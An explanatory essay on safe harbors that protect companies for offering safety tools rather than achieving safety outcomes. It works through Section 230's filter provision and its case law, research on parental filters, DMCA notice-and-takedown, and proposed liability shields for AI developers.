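# Safe Harbors That Reward Offering Safety Tools Rather Than Achieving Safety Outcomes

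## What a tool-based safe harbor is and how it could reduce harm

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a party from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. A tool-based safe harbor protects a company that offers a safety tool or follows a set procedure, regardless of what harm results. A safety tool is a feature or procedure that lets users, parents, other firms or the public avoid, report or detect harm, such as a content filter, a reporting button or a published safety protocol. Safe harbors in the law of online platforms often take this form, as do those in more recent proposals for companies that develop artificial intelligence.

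Suppose a stranger contacts a thirteen-year-old through a social media platform and harms her, and her parents sue the platform. The platform had parental controls that could have blocked messages from strangers, but the parents never turned them on. Under a tool-based safe harbor, the court asks whether the platform offered the kind of controls the statute describes. It did, so the suit ends, probably early and at little cost. Under a duty of reasonable care, the court asks whether the platform did what a careful company in its position would have done. It considers the controls, but also how hard they were to find, whether the company knew that hardly any parents used them, and whether it could have blocked strangers' messages to children from the start. The platform may still win, but only after answering those questions with evidence.

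The two rules overlap more than the example suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, points out that courts can and do consider voluntary industry standards when judging negligence. Following a recognised list of precautions therefore also helps a company's case under a reasonable-care rule, though it doesn't decide the case. A legislature can also combine the two rules. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes a proposal under which platforms would keep their immunity if they could show that they respond reasonably to unlawful uses of their services in general. This would work like a safe harbor with reasonable care as the condition for protection.

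Lawyers use several devices of differing strength to give this sort of protection. An affirmative defense is a set of facts that, if the defendant proves them, defeats a claim even when everything the plaintiff alleges is true. A rebuttable presumption is an instruction to assume something, such as that the company took reasonable care, until the other side proves otherwise. Under deemed compliance, courts and regulators must treat anyone who takes listed measures as having met the wider legal duty, as with the codes of practice under the UK's Online Safety Act. The opposite of these devices is an outcome duty, which courts or regulators judge by the harm that occurs or the level of safety reached.

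Even a duty to achieve an outcome may in practice become a duty to follow a list of steps. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined data protection law and British financial regulation, both of which demand results in apparently absolute terms. Once a regulator publishes guidance on how to achieve those results, its enforcement policy often limits the enforcement risk for firms that followed the guidance. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting standard as something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

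Statutes that contain a safe harbor seldom label it as one. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, found the phrase in only a handful of section titles in the United States Code, but hundreds of times in the code's annotations. The label comes mostly from other officials, including judges and agencies, who do not all use it the same way. In September 2025, Texas gave a safe harbor to small companies that suffer data breaches. Cronin (2025), in *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor?*, counted Texas sixth among the states with such a law, but added that the count depends on how one defines the term. In AI policy, the phrase also has a quite different meaning, legal protection for outside researchers and auditors who test models in good faith, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

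Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, says in Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) that safe harbors "are not the same thing as bright line rules." Her standard example is E-Verify, a federal database in which American employers can check whether a new employee may legally work. An employer who used it faces no penalty if the employee turns out to be ineligible. The rule doesn't address employers who check in some other way, such as by looking at a green card. They may be complying too, but they have to show it.

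### Design, performance and management rules

Regulation scholars' standard way of classifying rules helps show what is distinctive about tool-based safe harbors. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule prescribes a design or method, such as a device to install or steps to follow. A performance-based rule sets a level the firm must reach, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to meet it. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

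Food safety is their clearest case of management-based regulation. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to identify every point in production where they could remove or reduce a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and keep records that inspectors may read. The processors choose the limits. Massachusetts took a looser approach to toxic chemicals. Firms that use large quantities must write a plan to use less and have a state-authorized planner certify it, but the law does not require them to carry it out.

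Most tool-based safe harbors belong with the design rules, because they reward companies for having a specified feature. Those that reward a published safety protocol belong with the management rules, and some of them resemble the Massachusetts version, in which the document satisfies the law even if it changes little. None is a performance rule. The three-way division also doesn't capture that a safe harbor is an offer, whereas Coglianese and Lazer wrote about commands. A company can decline the offer, build something else, and accept the risk of liability under the general standard.

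Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance rules require a government that can measure results, or something closely correlated with them, at reasonable cost, while design rules require an industry with similar firms and stable technology. Otherwise, a prescribed device will be wrong for many firms from the start and for most of them as technology changes. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong theoretical case for management rules.

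Social media and AI look very much like that last situation. Harm online is hard to count, services differ enormously, and the products change every few months. Under this framework, requiring such companies to assess and control their own risks therefore looks better than giving them a fixed list of features. A list could still suit features such as blocking another user, which work in much the same way on nearly every service. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that management rules may not deliver their benefits, because firms will probably not carry out plans that cost them money unless the regulator can get them to include the public goal in their planning and then act on the plans.

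### Tool claims and residual-harm claims

A company that offers a safety tool, such as a filter for family computers, can face two kinds of lawsuit. A tool claim is a lawsuit over what the tool itself did, such as wrongly blocking or removing something. For example, a health charity might sue because the filter wrongly blocked its website. A residual-harm claim is a lawsuit over harm that happened even though the company offered the tool. For example, parents might sue after their child sees violent material, either because the filter missed it or because nobody had turned the filter on.

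Legal protection can cover either kind of claim, with very different effects on the company. Tool claims fall only on companies that provide tools, so a company with no filter never gets the charity's letter. If the law leaves these claims in place, it penalizes the companies that try. Protecting companies from tool claims removes that penalty and leaves the parents' case unchanged, so the company still has every reason it had before to keep children safe. This protection does have a downside for the charity, because a filter maker that nobody can sue for blocking the wrong sites has less reason to avoid blocking them.

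Protection from residual-harm claims is a much larger reward. It covers the suits a company has most reason to fear, and therefore the ones that give it a reason to do more than offer the tool. If the platform in the opening example were protected only from tool claims, it would have no protection against the parents' suit. Whether that suit survives depends on whether the statute covers residual harm, and laws called safe harbors can differ on this point.

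### Arguments for rewarding the tool

The simplest argument for a tool-based safe harbor is that a court can check whether a tool, such as a reporting button, exists. Outcomes are harder to check. Coglianese and Lazer note that assessing results is often difficult or prohibitively expensive, and much online harm happens in private, goes unreported, and has several causes. A platform that did a good deal for safety may have a bad year, and a careless one may have a good year by luck. If outcomes are mostly noise, companies learn little from penalties based on them.

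A safe harbor can also distinguish harm done by a developer from harm done by its users. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the fullest statement of this idea for AI, comparing AI developers with providers of other basic technologies. People defrauded over the telephone cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses electricity. The framework would therefore give developers certified by a licensed private body, with yearly audits, a safe harbor from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it could still be sued over harm from its own use of a model.

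This comparison is strong where the company is a mere conduit, but it weakens as the company's own design contributes more to the harm, for example when a platform recommends an adult stranger to a child. Phone companies also did not get their protection by offering subscribers call-blocking tools. And by the framework's own account, many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the United States.

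The framework also criticizes lawsuits as a way to influence how companies behave. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce few findings of fact and little precedent. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Plaintiffs have reason to pursue the party with the most money, even if another party is more to blame. Only about half of the money paid out reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines.

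Certainty is a separate reason to favor tool-based safe harbors. Companies invest more readily when they know what the law will count in their favor. *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov's theoretical study of uncertain legal standards, found that lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions and greater private gains. A safe harbor does little for a platform that must litigate for a year to learn whether it qualifies. *Designing Optimal Safe Harbors & Immunities*, a set of slides by Goldman, an internet law professor, recommends minimal prerequisites, brief text, no "weasel-words" and quick resolution.

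Uncertain liability can also make companies prefer not to know about problems. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors its systems lightly can plausibly say it did not know of a problem, while one that monitors rigorously creates records that others will use against it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insurance for AI systems, says that firms also bury forensic findings after accidents to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A safe harbor with fixed conditions removes this motive for avoiding knowledge, because what the company learns no longer affects whether it is protected, but it may also remove a motive for acting on what the company learns.

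The last argument concerns speech and is especially strong for platforms. When the law makes an intermediary liable for what others say, the intermediary's safest course is to remove anything doubtful. Wu calls this "collateral censorship" in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* and thinks it justifies limiting liability. A platform loses very little by deleting one lawful post but may be sued for leaving up an unlawful one. A tool-based safe harbor changes this incentive because the platform's protection no longer depends on judging each post correctly.

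### Arguments against

Critics focus first on how companies respond once the law defines what counts as compliance. Reed and colleagues raise this concern about the EU's AI Act, which sets out in detail the processes that developers of high-risk systems must follow. A regulator can confirm that a developer did the testing and completed the documents without judging whether the system is safe. Whether following these processes improves safety then depends on how well lawmakers guessed which ones would help.

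American children's privacy law shows how wide the gap between offering a safety tool and protecting users can be. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires a service to obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects personal information from children under thirteen. According to *Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026), many platforms responded by barring under-thirteens and asking users to state their own age. A child who lied was treated as having got around the safeguard, which moved responsibility from the design of the service to the child. The example is imperfect because the statute did not promise immunity for asking users their age, but it shows what companies tend to build when a cheap feature appears to meet a legal demand.

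Lists of tools also become outdated. Coglianese and Lazer noted that a rule requiring a particular technology can remove a firm's incentive to look for one that works better or costs less. Reed and colleagues find the same problem in the AI Act, where risks that nobody anticipated in 2024, such as AI-generated deepfakes, fall outside the most demanding obligations. A safe harbor can make this worse than an ordinary command would, because companies that want to keep their protection under an old list have a reason to lobby against changing it.

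The most serious objection is that a safe harbor weakens the incentive to do anything that is not on the list. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse, 2016) compares safe harbors with their opposite, "sure shipwrecks", which mark some conduct as certainly unlawful and leave the rest to a general standard. According to the legal blog note *Convergence versus bunching* (2015), Morse claims that the two kinds of rule create different incentives. Under a safe harbor, people move to the limit of what it protects. In Morse's example, lobbyists who hear that nobody will question food and drink for an official up to $10 will tend to spend exactly $10.

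This example shows how a tool-based safe harbor could both reduce harm and increase it. A company that would have offered no parental controls adds enough to qualify, while a company that would have gone further, perhaps by blocking strangers' messages to every child, does only what the safe harbor requires. Dropped precautions are the measures a company abandons or never takes because the safe harbor already protects it. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar problem in pollution control, where firms that must invest in a particular control technology may come to rely on it and neglect changes that would reduce their use of polluting chemicals.

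Morse gives an example from Texas. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that their special-education policies would not raise an audit flag if no more than 8.5 percent of their students were in special education. Although nobody had ordered districts to stop at 8.5 percent, the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 percent over the next decade. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017, after a federal letter of reprimand. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show how much of the fall the threshold caused, but it is hard to attribute to chance that the share ended up so close to the threshold.

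In that case the harm fell on children whom the safe harbor did not mention, and Morse thinks this is typical. She writes in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (2025) that safe harbors are invaluable administrative tools but can harm people outside their boundaries, especially when an intermediary such as an employer or a school applies them. Some employers may turn away anyone missing from E-Verify, including a lawful worker whose name the database misspells. A safe harbor for safety tools could similarly harm a child whose parents never open the settings menu, because a company protected for offering the menu has little legal reason to consider her.

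Even some people who favor more private oversight raise the same concern about AI developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that liability shields may have a place, mainly for misuse by users that even the best practices could not have prevented. But they warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad shield in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls blanket immunity in exchange for certification a "cruder proxy" for liability insurance. Illinois SB 3444, a similar proposal, would shield AI developers in exchange for published documents rather than certification.

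A legislature can offer companies less than full protection. One option in the private-governance framework is to replace its full safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Another is to limit full protection to incidents below some threshold, for example $500 million in property damage. According to the framework, a presumption covering all claims might lead some companies not to take part. The central difficulty of the design is that each condition that makes a safe harbor more demanding, such as proof that the tool works, also makes it less certain and less attractive. Goldman's advice to keep safe harbors brief, with minimal prerequisites, therefore conflicts with the critics' advice.

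### An illustrative model

An illustrative model with invented numbers helps to show which facts would settle the disagreement. Let H be the number of harmful incidents that would occur in a year without the tool. Three fractions determine how much of this harm the tool prevents. Coverage is the share of the harm that the tool could address. Uptake is the share of cases within that coverage in which the tool is in use. Efficacy is the share of harm it prevents where it is in use. D is the harm that results from dropped precautions, and it counts against the harm prevented.

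Net harm prevented = H × coverage × uptake × efficacy − D

If H is 1,000 incidents, coverage is 60 percent and efficacy is 50 percent, the tool would prevent 300 incidents if everyone used it. With lower uptake, it would prevent proportionally fewer. The example also assumes that dropped precautions lead to 100 more incidents.

| Uptake | Incidents the tool prevents | Net, after 100 from dropped precautions |
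|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | −85 |
| One third | 100 | 0 |
| 90% | 270 | +170 |

The low figure might describe a control that parents have to find and switch on, and the high one a default-on tool, which is active unless someone turns it off. With the same legal reward, the same tool does harm in the first row and considerable good in the last.

The break-even uptake is D divided by the product of H, coverage and efficacy, here 100/300, or one third. It rises quickly as efficacy or coverage falls. If efficacy is 25 percent instead of 50, break-even uptake is two thirds. If coverage is 20 percent and efficacy is 50, the tool can prevent at most 100 incidents, so even universal uptake only breaks even. If protection is limited to tool claims, the company remains liable for residual harm, so D should be close to zero, and then even 5 percent uptake produces a small net gain.

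Two of the quantities are easy to get wrong. Uptake is the share of incidents that would have happened in families using the tool, not the share of families using it. If 30 percent of families turn on parental controls but only 10 percent of the incidents would have happened in those families, because careful parents are more likely to use controls, the right figure is 10 percent and the tool prevents 30 incidents instead of 90. Efficacy often depends on what the company does after the user acts. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of how teenagers understand privacy and safety settings, observes that blocking or reporting only starts a request for protection, after which the platform classifies the incident, reviews the evidence, picks a remedy and decides whether to enforce it. A safe harbor that requires only a block or report button gives the company no reason to do those things well.

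The formula also overstates the law's benefit if the company would have offered the tool anyway. In that case the safe harbor prevents no additional incidents, but the 100 incidents from dropped precautions still occur. If the company already had an opt-in version with 5 percent uptake, and the law led it to switch to a default-on version with 90 percent uptake, the law prevents 255 incidents rather than 270, for a net reduction of 155.

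D is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because it includes precautions that a company never took. The effect of the threshold in Texas is visible because the state counted its special-education students both before and after 2004. To estimate D for a platform, a regulator would need a similar record of the company's safety work before the protection took effect and of what it stopped doing afterward.

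## Protection for filtering software under Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, contains a safe harbor for people who supply filters. Under 47 U.S.C. 230(c)(2)(B), nobody who runs or uses an online service is liable for giving other people "the technical means to restrict access" to material that the provider or user considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A company qualifies by supplying the tool, and doesn't have to register it, test it or report how many people use it.

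Subsection (c)(1), the better-known part of Section 230, bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of what other people post on it. A platform has that protection whether or not it offers any safety tool, whereas (c)(2)(B) protects the act of giving people a way to block material.

In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, traced the provision to two New York rulings. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an online service that did not screen what it carried, was not responsible for content it knew nothing about. In 1995 a state court held that Prodigy, a rival service, could be liable for libelous posts on its bulletin boards because it had chosen to exercise editorial control over them. After these rulings, a service that filtered but missed something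 was worse off than one that did not filter. Representative Chris Cox told the House that the threat of liability was deterring software companies from supplying filters to parents.

Congress considered two proposals for dealing with online pornography. The first was a ban on distributing it, and its supporters argued that parents lacked the technical skill to run filters. The second became (c)(2), and its supporters answered that a ban raised constitutional problems and that parents were better placed than officials to protect their children. Congress enacted both in February 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban the following year. The filter provision survived, but it remained doubtful whether parents would manage to use the tools.

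Section 230(b) lists Congress's aims, which include encouraging "technologies which maximize user control" over what people receive online (230(b)(3)) and removing "disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies" that parents can use (230(b)(4)). Both aims concern the supply and use of tools, and neither sets a target for how much harmful material children see.

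Section 230(d), which Congress added in 1998, creates a duty rather than a safe harbor. When an online service signs up a customer, it must tell the customer that parental control products are on the market and either say who currently sells them or show where to find out. The service may choose how to give this notice. Section 230 sets no penalty for failing to give it, and nothing in the text makes the protections in 230(c) depend on it.

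### Protection for a filter that blocks too much

The Ninth Circuit first applied (c)(2)(B) to a maker of blocking software in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango gave people free videos, games and music if they installed its programs and agreed to see advertisements. Kaspersky's security software classified those programs as adware, a kind of malicious software, and warned users against them. According to Zango, another warning stopped the installation even after users clicked "Allow", and a checkbox meant to end the repeated warnings did not work. Zango brought only tool claims, including interference with its contracts and trade libel.

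Zango argued that the statute protected only services that carry content, not programs running on a customer's own computer. The court disagreed because the statute's definition covers suppliers of filtering software that give many users access to a server, and Kaspersky's customers connected to its servers for updates. Almost any modern security product would pass this test.

Zango also argued that Kaspersky was overriding its customers' choices rather than giving them a tool. The court held that this would not matter even if it were true, because Kaspersky had made the means of blocking available, and a customer who disliked the result could uninstall the software and buy another company's. Kaspersky conceded at the hearing that its Section 230 protection did not depend on a warning or an override button. So a company can have this protection even if its override is broken or missing.

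Section 230(c)(2)(A), which protects a service that removes material itself, requires good faith, but the text of subparagraph (B) does not. Zango suggested too late in its appeal that the court should read the requirement into (B), and the judges left the question open. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. He imagined a browser that secretly filtered search results so that its users never found sites critical of the browser's maker. Those users could not protect themselves by switching to another product because they would not know they had a reason to switch.

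The dispute in *Enigma* came close to what Fisher feared. Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" to include programs that, in its view, users did not seem to like. Its software immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular products and, according to Enigma, blocked people from downloading them. Malwarebytes replied that the products used deceptive tactics to frighten people into buying them. The trial court concluded that *Zango* required a ruling for Malwarebytes.

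The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. The majority held that "objectionable" in the statute does not cover software that a company objects to because the software benefits a competitor. It relied on Congress's stated aims, which include preserving a competitive market, and reasoned that customers would not expect a filter to block useful products to stifle a rival. But it rejected Enigma's argument that the term covers only sexual or violent material. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson, dissenting, thought the majority's real complaint was that Congress had written the statute too broadly, and that a court has no power to correct that.

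The exception is narrow, so a health charity whose website a family filter wrongly blocks would still have no claim, because it does not compete with the filter's maker. But the exception has been a burden for security companies. The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes' appeal, the trial court dismissed the case again on other grounds, and the Ninth Circuit reversed again. In June 2024, seven years after the suit began, the trial judge in *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (Northern District of California) refused to dismiss it. No court had yet decided whether Enigma's products deserved the label. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, expects most security vendors never to flag another security vendor's product again, even when the warning would be right. If he is right, a rule meant to protect honest makers of security software benefits makers of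 fake security software.

Companies that rely on Section 230 in the western states may now wait longer for an appeals court to decide whether it protects them. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals that Meta had brought as soon as a trial judge let several claims against it proceed. The judges treated Section 230 as a defense to liability, not a right to avoid the lawsuit. The same reasoning should apply to a filter maker, which would have to keep litigating after an early loss before it could appeal. This makes a safe harbor less valuable, since a company pays for a long case even if it wins.

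### A tool that empties the Facebook feed

The provision also matters to outsiders who want to build tools for someone else's platform. Louis Barclay, a developer in Britain, made a browser extension called Unfollow Everything, which automatically unfollowed a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages. This emptied the news feed without removing any friends. Facebook sent him a cease-and-desist letter in 2021. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*, he took the tool down rather than risk a lawsuit. Barclay reported that his own time on Facebook fell dramatically, which is only one person's experience but suggests why users might want such a tool.

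Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, planned a second version that would also let users donate data to a study of how control over the feed affects well-being. In May 2024, before releasing the tool, he sued Meta, Facebook's owner. He asked the court to declare that (c)(2)(B) protected him from claims that he had breached a contract or broken federal and California computer-access laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in his support that Congress meant the provision for tools that users run alongside the platforms they already use, and that it also encourages tools against advertising trackers and stalkerware.

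In *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the judge in the Northern District of California did not reach that question. She dismissed the case on November 22, 2024, because there was no concrete dispute to decide. The dispute, she wrote, "must be about this tool, not a tool." Zuckerman had a design in pseudocode, an outline of a program that a computer cannot run, and Meta had never contacted him about it. Meta's letter to Barclay did not help his case because Barclay had no connection to Zuckerman.

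The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, which left Zuckerman free to build the extension and sue again. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented him, now lists the lawsuit as concluded and dismissed on its case page, *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Zuckerman had expected to finish the code within six weeks of a favorable ruling, but the court wanted the code before it would rule. A developer in his position has to build the tool, and probably attract a legal threat, before learning whether the safe harbor applies. This remains a disincentive to developing such tools, even though Congress wanted to remove such disincentives.

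Even a victory might have achieved little, because Facebook might still have blocked the extension by technical means, as Goldman points out in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*. Protection from lawsuits does not include a right to access someone else's service. A court would also have had to decide whether posts from a user's own friends become "objectionable" because the user wants an empty feed.

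### Harm that the filter misses

Zango and Enigma sued over blocking, and Zuckerman feared a suit over unfollowing. None of these disputes involved a claim over harm that a safety tool failed to prevent. Suppose a video site offers parents a filter, and a child sees a violent video that the filter missed. Under (c)(2)(B), the parents cannot hold the site liable for having supplied a filter. Prodigy faced roughly that problem in 1995. But the provision does not protect the site from a claim based on something else, such as its own decision to recommend the video to children. The site might well defend itself with (c)(1), but that defense would be just as strong if it had offered no filter.

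The protection for filtering software gives a large platform little extra reason to offer a filter, because Section 230(c)(1) already covers many of the suits that concern it most. It matters more to a company that sells only filters, whose main legal risk is a complaint from someone it blocked. The protection also gives companies little reason to drop other precautions, because offering a filter does not excuse harm from other causes.

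A suit by disappointed parents against the filter's maker is harder to classify. The company could argue that the parents are suing it "on account of" supplying the tool. The remark in *Zango* that an unhappy customer can buy a different product also favors the company, but the Ninth Circuit was discussing a product that blocked too much. The three disputes leave open whether a seller that promised to block all pornography is liable when its filter fails to do so. Section 230 sets no minimum performance standard for filters and gives no agency the job of testing them.

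### What happened in homes with filters

A market for filters did develop in the United States. *Protecting Teens Online* (Lenhart, 2005), a survey report for the Pew Internet & American Life Project, found that 54 percent of American families with teenagers and an internet connection used a filter, up from 41 percent in 2000. Zango's own complaint named McAfee, Norton and Webroot as competitors of Kaspersky that treated Zango's programs more leniently, so customers could choose how strict a product to buy.

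It is unclear how much of this market the law created. Cox and his co-sponsor, Ron Wyden, were already recommending "reasonably priced software" to parents in August 1995, before the provision existed. People would also have bought antivirus software under any liability rule. The Ninth Circuit did not decide a case against a filter maker under this provision until 2009. The protection may have discouraged lawsuits, or few people may have wanted to sue.

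In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the University of Oxford examined whether children with filters saw less harmful material. They first analyzed existing survey data on more than 18,000 young people in the European Union, comparing what parents reported about filters with what their children reported seeing. They then ran a similar study of about 1,000 British adolescents and their caregivers, registering their hypotheses and analysis beforehand to guard against picking out favorable results afterward.

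In the European data, filters explained less than half a percent of the variation in whether young people had encountered sexual material. Przybylski and Nash estimated that 17 to 77 households would have to use a filter to prevent one young person from encountering it, a reduction of about one to six percentage points. The British study found no significant protective effect.

Neither study assigned filters at random, so the results could be biased in either direction. Some parents install a filter because their child has already seen sexual material, which would make filters look less useful than they are. Careful parents may both install filters and supervise more closely, which would make filters look more useful than they are. Still, if filters kept most sexual material away from the children who had them, the difference would probably show up in surveys this large.

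Filters had done far better in technical tests. In 2007 a federal judge in Philadelphia found in *ACLU v. Gonzales*, a challenge to a later law against online pornography, that filters generally blocked about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. Part of the gap probably exists because a filter on the family computer doesn't block anything on a friend's phone. The way the studies measured exposure may explain some of the rest. Suppose a child would come across 50 explicit pages in a year, and a filter has a 95 percent chance of blocking each one. The filter would stop 47 or 48 of them on average, but the child would still have about a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one. A survey that recorded only whether the child saw anything would show almost no benefit.

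Later research has not filled this gap. *Do Parental Control Tools Fulfil Family Expectations for Child Protection?* (Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2024) reviewed studies of many kinds of parental control, including filters. Some studies reported benefits, others found no effect, and others found harm, including damage to trust between parents and children. A trial that randomly assigned filters to families and recorded how much harmful material their children saw, rather than whether they saw any, would give a much better estimate of the filters' effect.

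## Copyright notice and takedown

Section 230 does not apply to copyright, so it does not protect a platform whose users post pirated songs. Congress addressed this in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which added section 512 to Title 17 of the U.S. Code. Under section 512, an online service owes no money damages for its users' copyright infringement if it follows certain procedures. This protection is valuable because copyright damages can be large. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner who wins in court may claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A site liable for ten thousand songs could therefore owe from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion.

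Section 512 has separate safe harbors for companies that carry internet traffic, store temporary copies of it, host what users upload, or link to material elsewhere. The hosting provision covers services such as YouTube and Facebook. A court can order a protected host to remove material or close an account, but it cannot make the host pay.

### One notice from start to finish

Suppose a music teacher uploads a lesson to a video site, and the lesson contains forty seconds of a commercial recording. To qualify for the safe harbor, the site must already have designated an agent to receive copyright complaints, published the agent's contact details on its website, and filed them with the US Copyright Office, which keeps a public directory. A host without a designated agent has no safe harbor protection, however quickly it responds to complaints.

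The record label sends the agent a signed notice. The notice must name the recording, give the site enough information to find the lesson, and state the label's good-faith belief that neither the copyright owner nor the law permits the use. The label swears under penalty of perjury only that it has authority to act for the copyright owner.

To keep the safe harbor for the lesson, the site must then remove it "expeditiously". The statute sets no fixed deadline, and courts look at the circumstances of each case. The site does not have to decide whether the label is right. Leaving the lesson up is not an offense, but the site would have to defend any lawsuit over it on the merits, without the safe harbor.

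If the site removes the lesson, the teacher could bring a tool claim. Section 512 protects the site from that claim too, provided it acts in good faith, promptly tells her about the removal and lets her object. She objects by sending a counter-notice, in which she gives her name, address and telephone number, accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court, and swears under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake. The site passes the counter-notice to the label and must restore the lesson 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the label reports that it has sued her.

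If the counter-notice arrived on Monday, March 2, 2026, the lesson would go back online between March 16 and March 20. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020), the first full government study of the section, found this period too long for lawful speech to stay offline and too short for a copyright owner to prepare a federal lawsuit.

The procedure is riskier for the teacher than for the label. She must give her home address to a company that may sue her and swear that she believes the material was removed by mistake or misidentification, while the label swears only that it is authorized to act for the copyright owner. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in this process owes damages to those harmed, but courts require actual knowledge of the falsehood or willful blindness to it, so a sender who is merely careless is usually not liable. In *Lenz v. Universal Music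 Corp.* (2015), the Ninth Circuit required senders to consider fair use, the rule that permits some copying for purposes such as teaching and criticism. The Copyright Office questions that decision because it could make a sender liable for not considering fair use even when the material does infringe.

### Repeat infringers and what a host knows

Section 512 requires more of a company than Section 230's filter provision does. The host must act on each valid notice, not just offer a complaint form. In return, the law protects it from claims over the remaining harm, even if many other copies of the same recording stay on the site.

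Any service that wants one of the four safe harbors must also adopt a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell its users about the policy and "reasonably" implement it. Congress did not define these terms. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, has held that a repeat infringer can be someone whom copyright owners have repeatedly accused, even if no court has found them liable. But courts have also accepted unwritten policies whose details the company never shared with users. The Copyright Office doubts that a policy will deter users who cannot read it.

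A host also loses protection for material that it knows is infringing and fails to remove promptly. This includes both actual knowledge and "red flag" knowledge, meaning awareness of facts that make the infringement apparent. A host loses protection too if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

Under section 512(m), a host does not have to monitor its site to keep its protection, so courts have read these knowledge conditions narrowly. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains the appeals court's reasoning in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). If general awareness of piracy were enough, a host would have to search for infringing items in order to remove them, so only knowledge of specific infringing items counts. An executive who knows that the site is full of pirated television, but not which clips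 are pirated, has no duty to remove any of them. A host that pays people to watch uploads will learn of specific clips and acquire duties that a host waiting for notices does not have.

No agency checks whether a host's system works. The Copyright Office maintains the directory of agents but does not approve anyone's policy, and a company may learn that its policy was inadequate only after a copyright owner sues.

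### Standard technical measures

Under section 512(i), a service qualifies for the safe harbor only if it accommodates, and does not interfere with, "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. This condition could have made the safe harbor more demanding as technology improved. Software that recognizes a recording from its sound would be an obvious candidate. To count as standard, a measure must come from a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers, reached through an open, voluntary process involving several industries. It must also be available to anyone on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms and not impose substantial costs on services. The congressional committees urged the industries to begin talks quickly.

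In 2020 the Copyright Office found that nobody had ever designated a technology under this provision. It then studied the problem separately, received 57 comments, and reported in a letter to two senators that the standard-setting envisaged by Congress "has not come to pass" (U.S. Copyright Office, 2022).

Many copyright owners blamed the lack of a standard measure on the incentives of service providers, whose agreement the statute requires. While no standard measure exists, a service satisfies the condition by doing nothing. Once one exists, the service must accommodate it or lose its safe harbor, which would expose it to damages for what its users post. Agreeing to a measure can only add to a service's obligations. The service faces no penalty for refusing, because the statute sets no deadline and appoints nobody to decide if the talks fail.

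A company that has built a good matching system has another reason to refuse. If its system became a standard measure, it would have to be available to everyone, including rivals, on reasonable terms. Otherwise the company can keep the system to itself or license it to anyone it chooses.

Some service providers and their allies argued instead that online services have become too varied for common standards, and that voluntary tools have made such standards unnecessary. The variety of services may explain the lack of a universal measure, but it explains less well why there is none for a single medium such as recorded music, for which matching software has existed for years.

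Congress had taken its model from the copy protection on DVDs. But the film industry owned major patents on DVD players, which forced the other companies to negotiate. Copyright owners had no similar leverage over online services.

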